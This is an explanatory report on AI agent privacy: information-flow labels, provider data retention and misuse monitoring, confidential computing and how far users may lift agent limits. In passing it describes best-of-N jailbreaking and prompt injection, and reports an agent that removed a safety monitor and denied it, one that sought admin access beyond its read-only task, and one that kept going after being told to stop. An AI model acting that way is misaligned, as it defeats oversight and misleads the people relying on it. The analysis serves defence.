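| Answer for unknown recipients | Items leaked, one attack | Harmless tasks completed |
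|---|---:|---:|
| The model decides | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The owners in this test ignored every request for consent, so the 0% is a harsher result than real use would give. But the labels alone couldn't separate a harmless message from a leak. FlowSeal still relies on a model's judgement, but moves that judgement to where an attacker has much less influence.

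FlowSeal often failed to share information when it should have. In another test, where owners agreed to disclosure whenever the agent asked, FlowSeal delivered the information only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the four other defences tested. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, about 0.7 times per run instead of once. That can't be the whole reason, because the success rate fell by more than the number of requests did. A user whose doctor needs a medication list would find this failure as serious as a leak.

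### Costs and replies

Somebody has to assign the labels, but Shim and colleagues argue that much of the information already exists, since emails have senders and recipients and documents have sharing settings. These are reasonable starting points, but they can miss differences in sensitivity. A friend's email about a miscarriage and an invitation to a barbecue may have the same sender and recipient, yet the friend would probably feel very differently about who else could see each one. Sharing settings record who has access now, which may be more people than anyone intended.

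Labels also become stricter as data mixes, until almost nobody is allowed to read the result. Suppose an agent writes a report from several documents, and a colleague has an independent 90% chance of being allowed to read each one. The chance that the colleague is allowed to read the report is 35% with ten documents and 12% with twenty. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to test whether better system design could prevent this. Changing the number of agents, their connections and each agent's tools made a substantial difference, but no arrangement fully prevented the problem.

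Developers can relax the labels by estimating which inputs influenced a piece of text and ignoring the rest. This lets more data through, but a wrong estimate can release a secret. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict labels and has software find an approved way to continue after a block.

Otherwise the decision goes back to the user. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to the files and commands of a coding agent, sends blocked actions to the usual approval prompt. This brings back approval fatigue, though the questions are fewer and better chosen. The software can also show where the data came from and who would receive it. Kolluri and colleagues designed PRUDENTIA to prompt the user about each disclosure separately, because whether releasing private data is appropriate depends so much on the situation. That seems right, even though it means the user gets more questions.

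Finally, a permitted recipient can still receive too much data. If the airline may read a medical letter because the user once needed a wheelchair, the labels allow the agent to attach that letter to a question about baggage. FIDES can limit an answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction, but a yes-or-no answer can still reveal private information, such as whether the user has cancer. Because labels only control who receives data, developers still need something like AirGapAgent or ToolMinimize to limit how much each recipient gets.

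## Storing user data and checking it for misuse

Labels can keep a passport number away from a review site, but the company that runs the agent usually receives the number too. How the company handles it depends on company rules and the law, though in a few products encryption or hardware prevents the company from reading it. Companies also have a safety reason to keep user data, because they can recognise some kinds of misuse only by reviewing many past conversations.

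### What an agent service accumulates

A chatbot's records are mostly what the user typed, but an agent's also include much of what it read. ChatGPT agent, which ChatGPT Work replaced, operated web pages by taking screenshots of its browser, which could capture something like a bank statement. OpenAI stored those screenshots with the conversation, along with the agent's browsing history. An agent with connectors may also hold copies of emails and calendar entries. It may even save memories without being asked. For example, after booking several rides to the same clinic, it might note that the user is having treatment there.

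OpenAI's Computer History, a ChatGPT feature for Macs, collects data even when the user isn't talking to ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we're opting into*, it logs what the user clicks and types, then suggests tasks to automate or finishes something the user started. It is off by default and doesn't capture images, video or audio. The logged events stay on the computer only temporarily, but the memories made from them remain until the user deletes them. Keeping the log only temporarily therefore protects the user less than it seems to. If someone types a letter to a divorce lawyer, for example, a memory of the divorce may remain after the keystrokes are deleted.

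### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them. It then removed deleted chats and their screenshots from its systems within 90 days. The company's general privacy policy, in a copy on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, sets a 30-day limit for removing deleted personal data. The policy makes exceptions for security, safety and legal reasons, and for data that OpenAI has already separated from the user's account for training.

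A limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors could look at ChatGPT agent content, including screenshots, to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, or handle a legal matter. They could also look at it to improve the models, unless the user had opted out. OpenAI says it logged all such access.

The help page is inconsistent about training. One passage says that OpenAI used Plus and Pro customers' data to improve its models if they had opted in, and another says that it did so unless they had opted out. The page also explains how to turn the setting off, which suggests that it was on by default. OpenAI excluded business customers' data by default.

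Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*. "Interactions" could mean only what users tell Muse, or it could also include the mail Muse reads for them, which would be a much larger and more sensitive collection. Meta says it keeps Muse conversations separate from its ad-targeting systems. But according to Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch*, Meta acknowledges that actions such as purchases could still influence the ads a user sees.

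Anthropic also keeps what people on its consumer plans send and receive, including in Claude Code. Customers on these plans mostly have to rely on deletion and opt-outs. OpenAI and Anthropic offer stronger protections to businesses.

### Why disconnecting an account erases nothing

When a user disconnects an account, the service cancels the agent's access token. This stops the agent from reading new data but doesn't delete copies it has already made. Memory settings have a similar limit. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that users can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent received earlier. Users can separately ask OpenAI to delete it.

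Suppose an agent finds a hospital letter in a mailbox while booking a trip to Boston. The user then disconnects the mailbox. In a typical design, the letter's contents could survive in several places:

| Where the information is | What removes it |
|---|---|
| The conversation, including any screenshots | Deleting the conversation |
| A saved memory that the user has treatment in Boston | Deleting the memory |
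| A message asking the hotel for a room near the hospital | Nothing the user controls, because the hotel has it |
| A model trained on the conversation | Deleting the original has no effect on a finished model |

People can easily miss the saved memory because ChatGPT stores memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat doesn't delete them. If a user deletes the memory while the mailbox is still connected, the agent may read the letter again next month and save a new memory.

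Developers could make this easier by recording which account each memory came from. When a user disconnects a mailbox, the software could then list the memories drawn from it and offer to delete them. Information-flow control already tracks where data came from. The user would still have to decide whether to delete a memory that combines a hospital letter with a calendar entry.

### What data protection law asks

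The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) legally requires companies to practise data minimisation. They must also collect personal data only for specified purposes, avoid reusing it in ways incompatible with those purposes, and keep it no longer than those purposes require. People can ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims.

Agents make all of these duties harder to meet. A request to find one flight confirmation hardly justifies copying a whole inbox, and a person who shares mail so that an agent can book a hotel hasn't obviously agreed to have it used to train a model. Safety monitoring is easier to justify, and OpenAI lists it as a purpose in its European privacy policy, but the company must still show that it needs the data for as long as it keeps it.

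The GDPR covers personal data and sets no fixed number of days for keeping it, permitting retention that a company can justify. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, therefore overgeneralizes in reporting that banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't adopt models with 30-day retention because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately calls such retention awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records. A law firm may also have promised its clients that nobody else will hold their files.

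### Processing on the user's device

The simplest way to keep content from a provider is not to send it. solstone, a personal memory app from the small company sol pbc, runs its language model on the user's computer by default. AppleInsider's *A detailed explanation of Apple's Secure Exclaves has been shared* (2026) describes a related Apple technique, in which a protected part of the device can analyse audio and video for features such as Siri Recaps without saving a recording that the user or the rest of the system can open.

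Local processing protects user data from the provider, its cloud host and anyone who breaks into either. It doesn't protect data from a thief who unlocks the device, or from a shop the agent sends it to. The main drawback is that the agent is less capable, because the strongest models are far too large to run on a laptop.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing aims to provide similar privacy on a bigger machine. The data is readable only inside protected hardware, so the machine's operator cannot see it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute use this general approach for requests too demanding for a phone.

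The user's device has to know that it is talking to such a machine and not an ordinary server. It finds out through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about itself and the software it is running. For solstone's optional cloud service, jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe roughly these steps:

1. The user's device asks the server for signed evidence before it sends a credential or any content.
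2. It verifies the signatures on the processor and graphics chip against their manufacturers, AMD and NVIDIA, and refuses a processor whose firmware is too old.
3. It compares the software the server started with against values built into the app, which is open source.
4. If everything matches, it sends the data through an encrypted session tied to that machine. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

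The app contains the expected values, so sol pbc can't change what the device accepts without releasing a new version, which others could inspect.

The service runs in Microsoft's cloud, on hardware that keeps Microsoft from reading user data. Whether sol pbc can read it depends on the software. Attestation identifies the program a server is running but doesn't show that the program is harmless, so a server could pass every check while copying each request to a log. To check for this, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it builds into the program that attestation identified. *confidential processing is open to everyone* (jer and extro, 2026) reports that two of sol pbc's own builds came out identical, but that nobody outside the company had yet tried to reproduce them.

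The hardware and the attestation also have to work as intended. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports a possible weakness in the attestation step. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* whether server-side trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a chip, solve the problem for private messages. They find AI features that run entirely on the device less concerning. With end-to-end encryption, the messaging company has no readable copy of a message, but confidential computing creates one on a server and relies on the hardware to protect it.

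Meta planned a protected mode for Muse called Confidential VM. It would use a key that only the user holds to encrypt the whole cloud computer running that user's agent. Muse launched without this mode on September 8, 2026, and Chen reported the next day that Meta intended to add it later in the year.

The phrase "only the user holds" may be misleading for an agent that works overnight. The agent needs readable data while its user is asleep, so the protected machine would have to keep the key or the decrypted data during that time. The user would then be relying on the hardware as well as the key. Confidential VM also wouldn't have kept Matt Robb's address from the keyboard buyer, because it protects data from Meta, not from the agent's mistakes.

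### Customer-held keys and zero data retention

With customer-held keys, the provider stores encrypted data and the customer controls the key. A thief who copies the storage or an employee who browses it can't read the data. The customer can cut off later access by withdrawing the key. But an ordinary model needs readable text to answer a request, so the provider's systems still process the decrypted content while answering.

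In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers who build on its models zero data retention (ZDR), meaning it won't keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. By default, OpenAI keeps logs from these customers for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that in 2025, during a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data. Users can't rely on a deletion button if a court can stop the company from deleting their data, but ZDR leaves much less data to preserve or steal.

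| Arrangement | Protects against | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | The provider and its cloud host | A stolen or infected device |
| Confidential computing | The cloud host, and the provider if the software has no way to export data | Flawed hardware, or software that nobody has checked |
| Customer-held keys | People who get at the stored copy | The provider's systems while they process a request |
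| Zero data retention | Anyone who looks for the data later | The provider's systems while they process a request, and excluded features |

The excluded features are a serious problem for agents, because agents work better with a memory. OpenAI's dedicated interface for agents isn't eligible for ZDR and stores the agent's data until someone deletes it. A developer can instead build an agent on OpenAI's general interface, which is eligible, and keep the history on its own computers. OpenAI may still hold an encrypted cache of a prompt for up to 24 hours, and any outside tool the agent calls follows its own retention rules.

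Anthropic has similar exceptions. Its zero data retention agreements don't cover beta products unless the customer negotiates coverage separately, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them.

### Misuse that shows only over time

ZDR makes some safety work harder. According to The Next Web, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may reveal preparations for an attack.

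Repeated attempts are another case. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that the model will answer one. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, 300 variations have about a 95% chance of producing at least one answer:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a user makes 300 attempts at misuse and one succeeds, a filter that checks each request separately may not detect anything unusual about the successful one. The misuse is much easier to detect with a stored record of the other 299.

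Stolen passwords and access keys also show up mainly as a change in behaviour. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some of the misuse the company had seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal activity. This monitoring needs a record of normal use for comparison.

OpenAI adds agent failures to the list, such as an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop, as Summer Yue complained one did in her inbox. Detecting this requires both the earlier instruction and the latest deletion. Both occur within one task, so software on the user's side could often catch the failure. It is therefore a weaker argument for keeping data at the provider than an attack spread across several accounts.

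With only 30 days of history, a question asked in March can't be connected with a related one asked in May. An attacker who knows the limit can wait for earlier questions to be deleted before asking the next one, although waiting slows the attack.

A company can also learn from stored conversations without staff reading them individually. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group without identifying details. It discards groups that are too small. Staff might learn that many people want help with tax forms without seeing anyone's form. Clio is useful for studying general use and can reveal an unusual cluster of accounts. Software still has to read the conversations, so Clio limits what staff see more than what the company collects.

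### Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across interactions while continuing to offer zero data retention (ZDR). In a ZDR deployment, the content stays in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems examine related interactions there. If they detect a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

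OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the content, even after an alert, so the customer investigates using its own records. A customer that appeals can choose to share relevant material. The one exception is images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images and has people review them, because US law requires the company to report such material.

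False alarms are a problem for this design because OpenAI has to decide on enforcement from a category and a severity level. A hospital that studies poisons might look alarming on both, and to clear itself it may have to hand over the conversations that the system was meant to keep private. Sharing them is voluntary, but a customer about to lose access will feel pressure to do it.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a broader rollout and a technical white paper for September. OpenAI's documentation now refers to that white paper and describes three arrangements:

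| Arrangement | Where content stays | Review by OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | No, apart from the image exception |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages | No, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | With OpenAI, for content its software flags | Possible |

OpenAI has the final say over which one applies. After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and use Private Retention instead. It can also impose Safety Retention if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. These powers are understandable, since a provider that suspects a customer of planning an attack will want to see more, but they make the promise in the August announcement more conditional than it sounded.

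### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule mainly affected businesses that had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that retention is needed to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

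By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. The reviewers can't alter the log of their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that under Anthropic's general policy, flagged content can remain for up to two years.

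Some customers refused to accept the rule. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. In a risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow.

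In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data and send any flags directly to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. Customers can adopt the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but customers pay their cloud providers for storage.

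Anthropic's *Covered Models* list, which extends to Fable 5.2 from November 2026, still gives 30 days as the default minimum retention period. Eligible customers can temporarily use ZDR with the Fable models for internal business applications while Anthropic introduces EFS in phases. Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped its retention requirement therefore overstates the change.

The two companies' approaches have therefore become more similar. After OpenAI's preview, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cited Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic also leaves much of the investigation to the customer.

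Flagging suspected misuse to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose access key has been stolen, for example, wants to know quickly and is well placed to find out what happened. But if the customer is the attacker, the flag warns them. Anthropic partly addresses this by still running its real-time filters on all traffic and reserving the right to withdraw ZDR after misuse. However, the company had already said that filtering individual requests was insufficient.

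Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers in regulated industries now also have to staff the queue of alerts themselves. A large bank already has people for this, but a ten-person clinic probably doesn't, so its alerts could go unread and misuse could go unnoticed.

### Checking that nobody can look

The best criticism of both schemes, made in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, is that a promise that employees can't see the data is weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. The provider writes the scanning software, which has to unlock the text to read it, wherever the text is stored. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its specific criteria for what counts as unsafe.

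Those criteria affect privacy as well as fairness. An alert with ten possible categories and four levels of severity can take only 40 forms, so it carries just over five bits of information, far too little to reveal a document's full contents. But if a provider secretly defined one category as "mentions a planned merger", a single alert would reveal the merger. Such a small signal is safe only if the customer knows what each value means and can trust the software to follow the definitions.

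Gogia considers the general approach perfectly feasible and sees verification as the hard part. Confidential computing could help by running the scanner inside protected hardware. The customer's system could then release the decryption key only after checking that the hardware was running an approved version of the scanner. Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that customers can audit those guarantees.

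The talk also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are probably the most persistent, because the scanner must change whenever attackers change their methods, and each new version needs checking before customers release their keys to it. Publishing the scanner's code would make the checks much easier, but it would also let attackers practise against it.

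Neither PSP nor EFS covers people on personal plans, who may be sharing medical letters and family messages. Meta's Confidential VM would give Muse's users stronger protection than personal plans usually offer. It would also bring the same conflict to a consumer product, because a company that can't read what an agent is doing needs another way to detect when someone is using the agent for fraud.

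## When a user's choice makes the agent less safe

Few people would object to a developer stopping a fraudster's agent, but it is harder to decide whether the developer should step in when an ordinary user switches off a safety check, connects an account full of other people's messages, or tells the agent to do something the user may regret. The answer depends on who could be hurt and whether the instruction really came from the user.

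### Three different conflicts

Some users accept a risk to themselves. For example, someone who lets an agent delete their old photos without asking may lose pictures they wanted. The developer can warn them and keep a copy for 30 days, but refusing to allow this at all would override the user's judgement about their own property.

In other cases the risk falls on someone else, such as when a user tells an agent to forward a colleague's medical note or work unsupervised on a database that customers depend on. The user's consent isn't enough, because the people at risk haven't consented.

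An instruction that appears to come from the user may actually come from a prompt injection, a thief with a stolen password, or a child holding a parent's phone. In those cases, blocking the action protects the user's control. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's published rules for its models, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should still ask when the payee's bank details have changed. The user authorised the payments, but changed details are a common sign of invoice fraud, and answering one question takes little effort.

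Software often can't distinguish a legitimate request from misuse or an attack. If an agent is about to upload a customer list to an unfamiliar address, the owner may be backing up the business's data, an employee may be taking the list to a competitor, or the agent may be following an instruction hidden in a web page. The tool call could be identical in all three cases, so many limits apply to the action regardless of the reason for it.

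### Which limits users can lift

Developers and employers restrict agents in several ways, and users can undo some of them:

| Limit | Who can lift it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside | The user | Leave auto mode, or run the command personally |
| Auto mode sets aside user rules that allow almost any command | The user | Switch to another mode |
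| ChatGPT agent required confirmation before "consequential actions" | Seemingly only OpenAI | Change the product |
| OpenAI's models should refuse what its fixed rules forbid | OpenAI | Change the rules |
| OpenAI adds safeguards for users under 18 | OpenAI | Change the rules |
| A company sets its own limits on Claude Code | The company's administrator | Change the company's settings |

The first limit restricts the agent more than the user. It works well against prompt injection, because injected instructions can't approve their own upload. It does little to stop a dishonest employee, who could run the command by hand even without an agent.

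Leaving auto mode can make the agent less safe in a way users may not notice. Auto mode suspends broad permission rules, but Anthropic leaves them in the user's settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. Suppose someone once allowed every Python command and now leaves auto mode to send a single file. Until they switch back, the agent can run any Python program without a prompt or a review. It is much safer for the user to run the command that sends the file themselves, so the software should probably suggest that first.

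Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone, or add rules to the list of things it never approves, even when an employee asks. The added rules only guide the automated reviewer, so a company that wants a ban to apply in every mode also needs an ordinary deny rule or a network block.

ChatGPT agent's confirmation requirement presented users with one decision at a time. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that OpenAI still left users to make the trade-offs about what information to provide. A compulsory prompt guarantees only that the user sees it. It can't prevent approval fatigue, and it appears only if the product has identified the action as consequential.

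Age limits have a different drawback, because enforcing them more strictly means collecting more personal data. Neither a teenager nor an app's developer can turn off OpenAI's under-18 safeguards by instructing the model, but a teenager can lie about their age or borrow an adult's account. To prevent that, OpenAI would need more information about the age of every user, including adults.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

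The rules on refusals and age come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI rewrote it on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

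In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions in more detail. The "root" rules come first, and nobody can override them during a conversation. They are followed by OpenAI's rules for particular products or ages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that a model may drop when the context suggests it. Web pages, files and tool results have no authority of their own, so a model should ignore any instruction hidden in them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

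When the risk is the user's own, OpenAI wants the model to warn the user and then let them decide. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has made. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this restraint by arguing that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

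The new edition's guidance on scope adds that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to email a file shouldn't ask another agent to email it.

User control over side effects is more contentious. OpenAI asks models to prefer reversible actions, keep them in proportion to the task and avoid bad surprises. The October edition moved this principle from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no functional difference. The change seems reasonable for effects on the user's own files, but side effects often affect other people. If a user says "don't worry about breaking anything" about a shared folder, the colleagues who use it would probably disagree. Root rules still cover the worst cases, and one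 such rule requires a model to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even in what looks like a test.

The privacy guidance draws on contextual integrity. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". If a user has told it about her pregnancy, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal the news. An inferred preference can never outweigh an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The model also shouldn't claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has.

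Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened, but the two companies mostly agree on user authority. Under the text Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should generally lean towards respecting a person's choice when a legal activity endangers only that person. It should stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, handle entrusted information responsibly, and not harm third parties on a user's behalf. Anthropic also thinks stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

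The companies differ more on what a business customer may take away from its users. Anthropic lets businesses restrict Claude but not turn it against users. Whatever the business says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and should refuse to take part in collecting their data illegally. OpenAI's root rules also bind business customers, and OpenAI commits to safeguarding privacy wherever its models run. But it promises to be open about the rules behind a model's behaviour only in its own consumer products. It encourages businesses to do the same but doesn't require it. OpenAI expected developers who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. That might happen with a shopping app, but an employee usually can't switch away from their employer's agent.

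These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode caught the mismatch.

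### People who never agreed

Privacy International wants people to ask, each time they use an agent, what happens to "your family's data, or your employer's data". Meta's Muse is a concrete case where this question arises.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates files on its user and on the people mentioned in chats, messages and emails it has read, whether or not those people use Muse. The files record how the user met them, what interests they share, their disputes, and "tensions and alliances" within the group. Meta didn't dispute these findings. It said Muse remembers what matters to the user, "including information about others that you choose to share", and doesn't pass the data to other people's agents. Meta does collect lessons from many users' agents to improve the product, after the agents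 remove identifying details.

Meta can reasonably argue that people have always kept address books and diaries about their friends, and that an assistant would be poor if it couldn't note that a user's sister is vegetarian. But a friend who confided in the user about a quarrel wasn't confiding in software on a company's computers. Storing a fact for a particular errand, such as the sister's diet before a dinner, is fairly easy to justify, but a constantly updated map of who is feuding with whom is much harder to justify because few errands need it.

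Users operate all the controls Meta described to TIME. They decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. But forgetting doesn't necessarily erase the original message, and Muse's instructions include "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". OpenAI's rule against false claims of deletion seems much better, although it applies only to OpenAI's own models.

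For everyone else, Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports that there is no way to opt out. A contact can ask the user to make Muse forget them, if they know that the user has Muse. Declining to use an agent doesn't help much either. Suppose one person in a hundred has connected a mailbox to an agent, and these people are spread evenly. Someone who writes to 150 people then has a 78% chance of appearing in at least one of those mailboxes:

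1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Where the GDPR applies, a user's contact can ask Meta to erase their data. But to find it, Meta would have to search the separate cloud computers of millions of users for one person's name, which would intrude on all of them. The encryption Meta plans to offer would protect users from the company, but it would also make that search impossible and leave their contacts with nobody to ask for erasure.

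People who don't want agents to keep files on them could join a list. Each user's agent software could check the list locally before saving anything about a contact, so Meta wouldn't need to search anyone's data. The list would be imperfect, because people would have to give their names or addresses to join, and different people share names. An agent could also ask contacts before disclosing something about them, as FlowSeal does with the owners of protected records, but this suits occasional sensitive facts better than every line in an inbox.

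### How much control users should have

One argument for giving users wide control is that people generally decide what happens to their own files, and using an agent doesn't take away that right. Another is that users' needs vary more than a developer can foresee. For example, a novelist might back up manuscripts to a private server, and a universal ban on unfamiliar destinations would block every backup as if it were a leak.

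Users also have reasons not to trust the company that sets the limits, because it has its own interests. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, warns in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" can suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest, which today's products don't have. If that is right, users can't assume that a developer's restrictions are meant to benefit them.

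Finally, rigid limits can backfire. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose users would otherwise suffer 100 dangerous uploads and 100 dangerous deletions. A system whose upload block users can override stops 60 of the uploads and 90 of the deletions, or 150 in all. Making the block absolute raises the total to 180, but a share q of users get so annoyed that they switch everything off. The absolute block does better only if

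180(1 − q) > 150,

which means that q must be below one in six. Nobody has published a measurement of q for a real agent. Since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already began with prompts switched off, one in six doesn't seem far-fetched.

Supporters of firm limits reply that much of this control is nominal, because people so often approve requests without thinking. Some losses are also permanent, so users can't undo them by changing their minds later. And when the harm falls on others, the user's autonomy does little to justify it, just as owning a car doesn't entitle anyone to drive it without brakes.

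Both sides have good arguments, but they mostly apply to different conflicts, and the hard cases combine those conflicts. The argument from ownership is strong when users risk only their own property and very weak when they risk someone else's. When an instruction isn't really the user's, both sides should want the agent to stop.

### A client's file and a personal account

Suppose an employee of an accounting firm tells an agent to send a client's tax file to the employee's personal email so they can finish the work at the weekend.

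The employee can already open the file and could attach it to an email in ten seconds. They have a deadline and a sensible purpose. If the agent refuses, they will probably send it by hand and may lose patience with the agent's other checks. On this view, the agent is a tool, and supervising staff isn't its job.

An employee might ask a firm's agent to copy a client's file to a personal account. The file doesn't belong to the employee or the agent's developer. The client, who gave it to the firm, never sees the request but bears most of the harm if someone breaks into the account. The firm can't reliably get the copy back. The employee might also be about to join a competitor, or the request might come from someone using a stolen login.

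The case for refusing is stronger here because the ownership argument doesn't apply and the firm is better placed to decide than the employee or the developer. The agent should decline, explain why, and offer a link to the file in the firm's own storage. An administrator can make an exception. Refusing would sometimes delay honest work and wouldn't stop a determined thief, but it would make bad transfers harder, and an attacker who controls only the agent would get nothing.

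A self-employed accountant has no administrator and may use their "personal" account for business, so a fixed ban would be wrong for them. The agent should ask once, naming the client, the file and the address, and then do as they say. If the login might be stolen, the agent should ask through a separate channel, such as the accountant's phone, because a thief who has taken over the session can answer any question asked there.

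If the firm has written its ban into the application, OpenAI's ranking settles the case, because a developer's instruction outranks a user's. Otherwise, the answer is less obvious. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example fits that description because the user never asked the model to tell her colleagues, whereas the accountant has explicitly ordered the disclosure.

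### Defaults as choices made for the user

Most users never face these arguments because they keep the product's default settings. OpenAI makes most of its rules defaults that users and developers can change. This formally preserves their freedom, but whoever sets the defaults still decides for users who never check their settings.

In 2026, for example, Anthropic changed the default mode from manual approval to automated review. Every session has to start in some mode, so Anthropic had to choose a default, and manual approval had been its choice too. The new default probably helps people who had been approving everything. People who read approval prompts carefully can change mode with a keyboard shortcut, but only if they notice that the prompts have stopped.

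Anthropic gave businesses more warning than individuals. Enterprise administrators were to receive an email before the switch and had time to review it, while individual Claude Code users got a notice inside the product. The extra warning makes sense because companies are responsible for other people's data. But the October extension to most Claude apps also affects people whose agents may handle family mail, and they have no administrator to review the change for them.

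Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more proposed code changes, and agents that work longer without interruption make its products more attractive. That doesn't make the default wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from errands as well as programming before accepting the default for errands.

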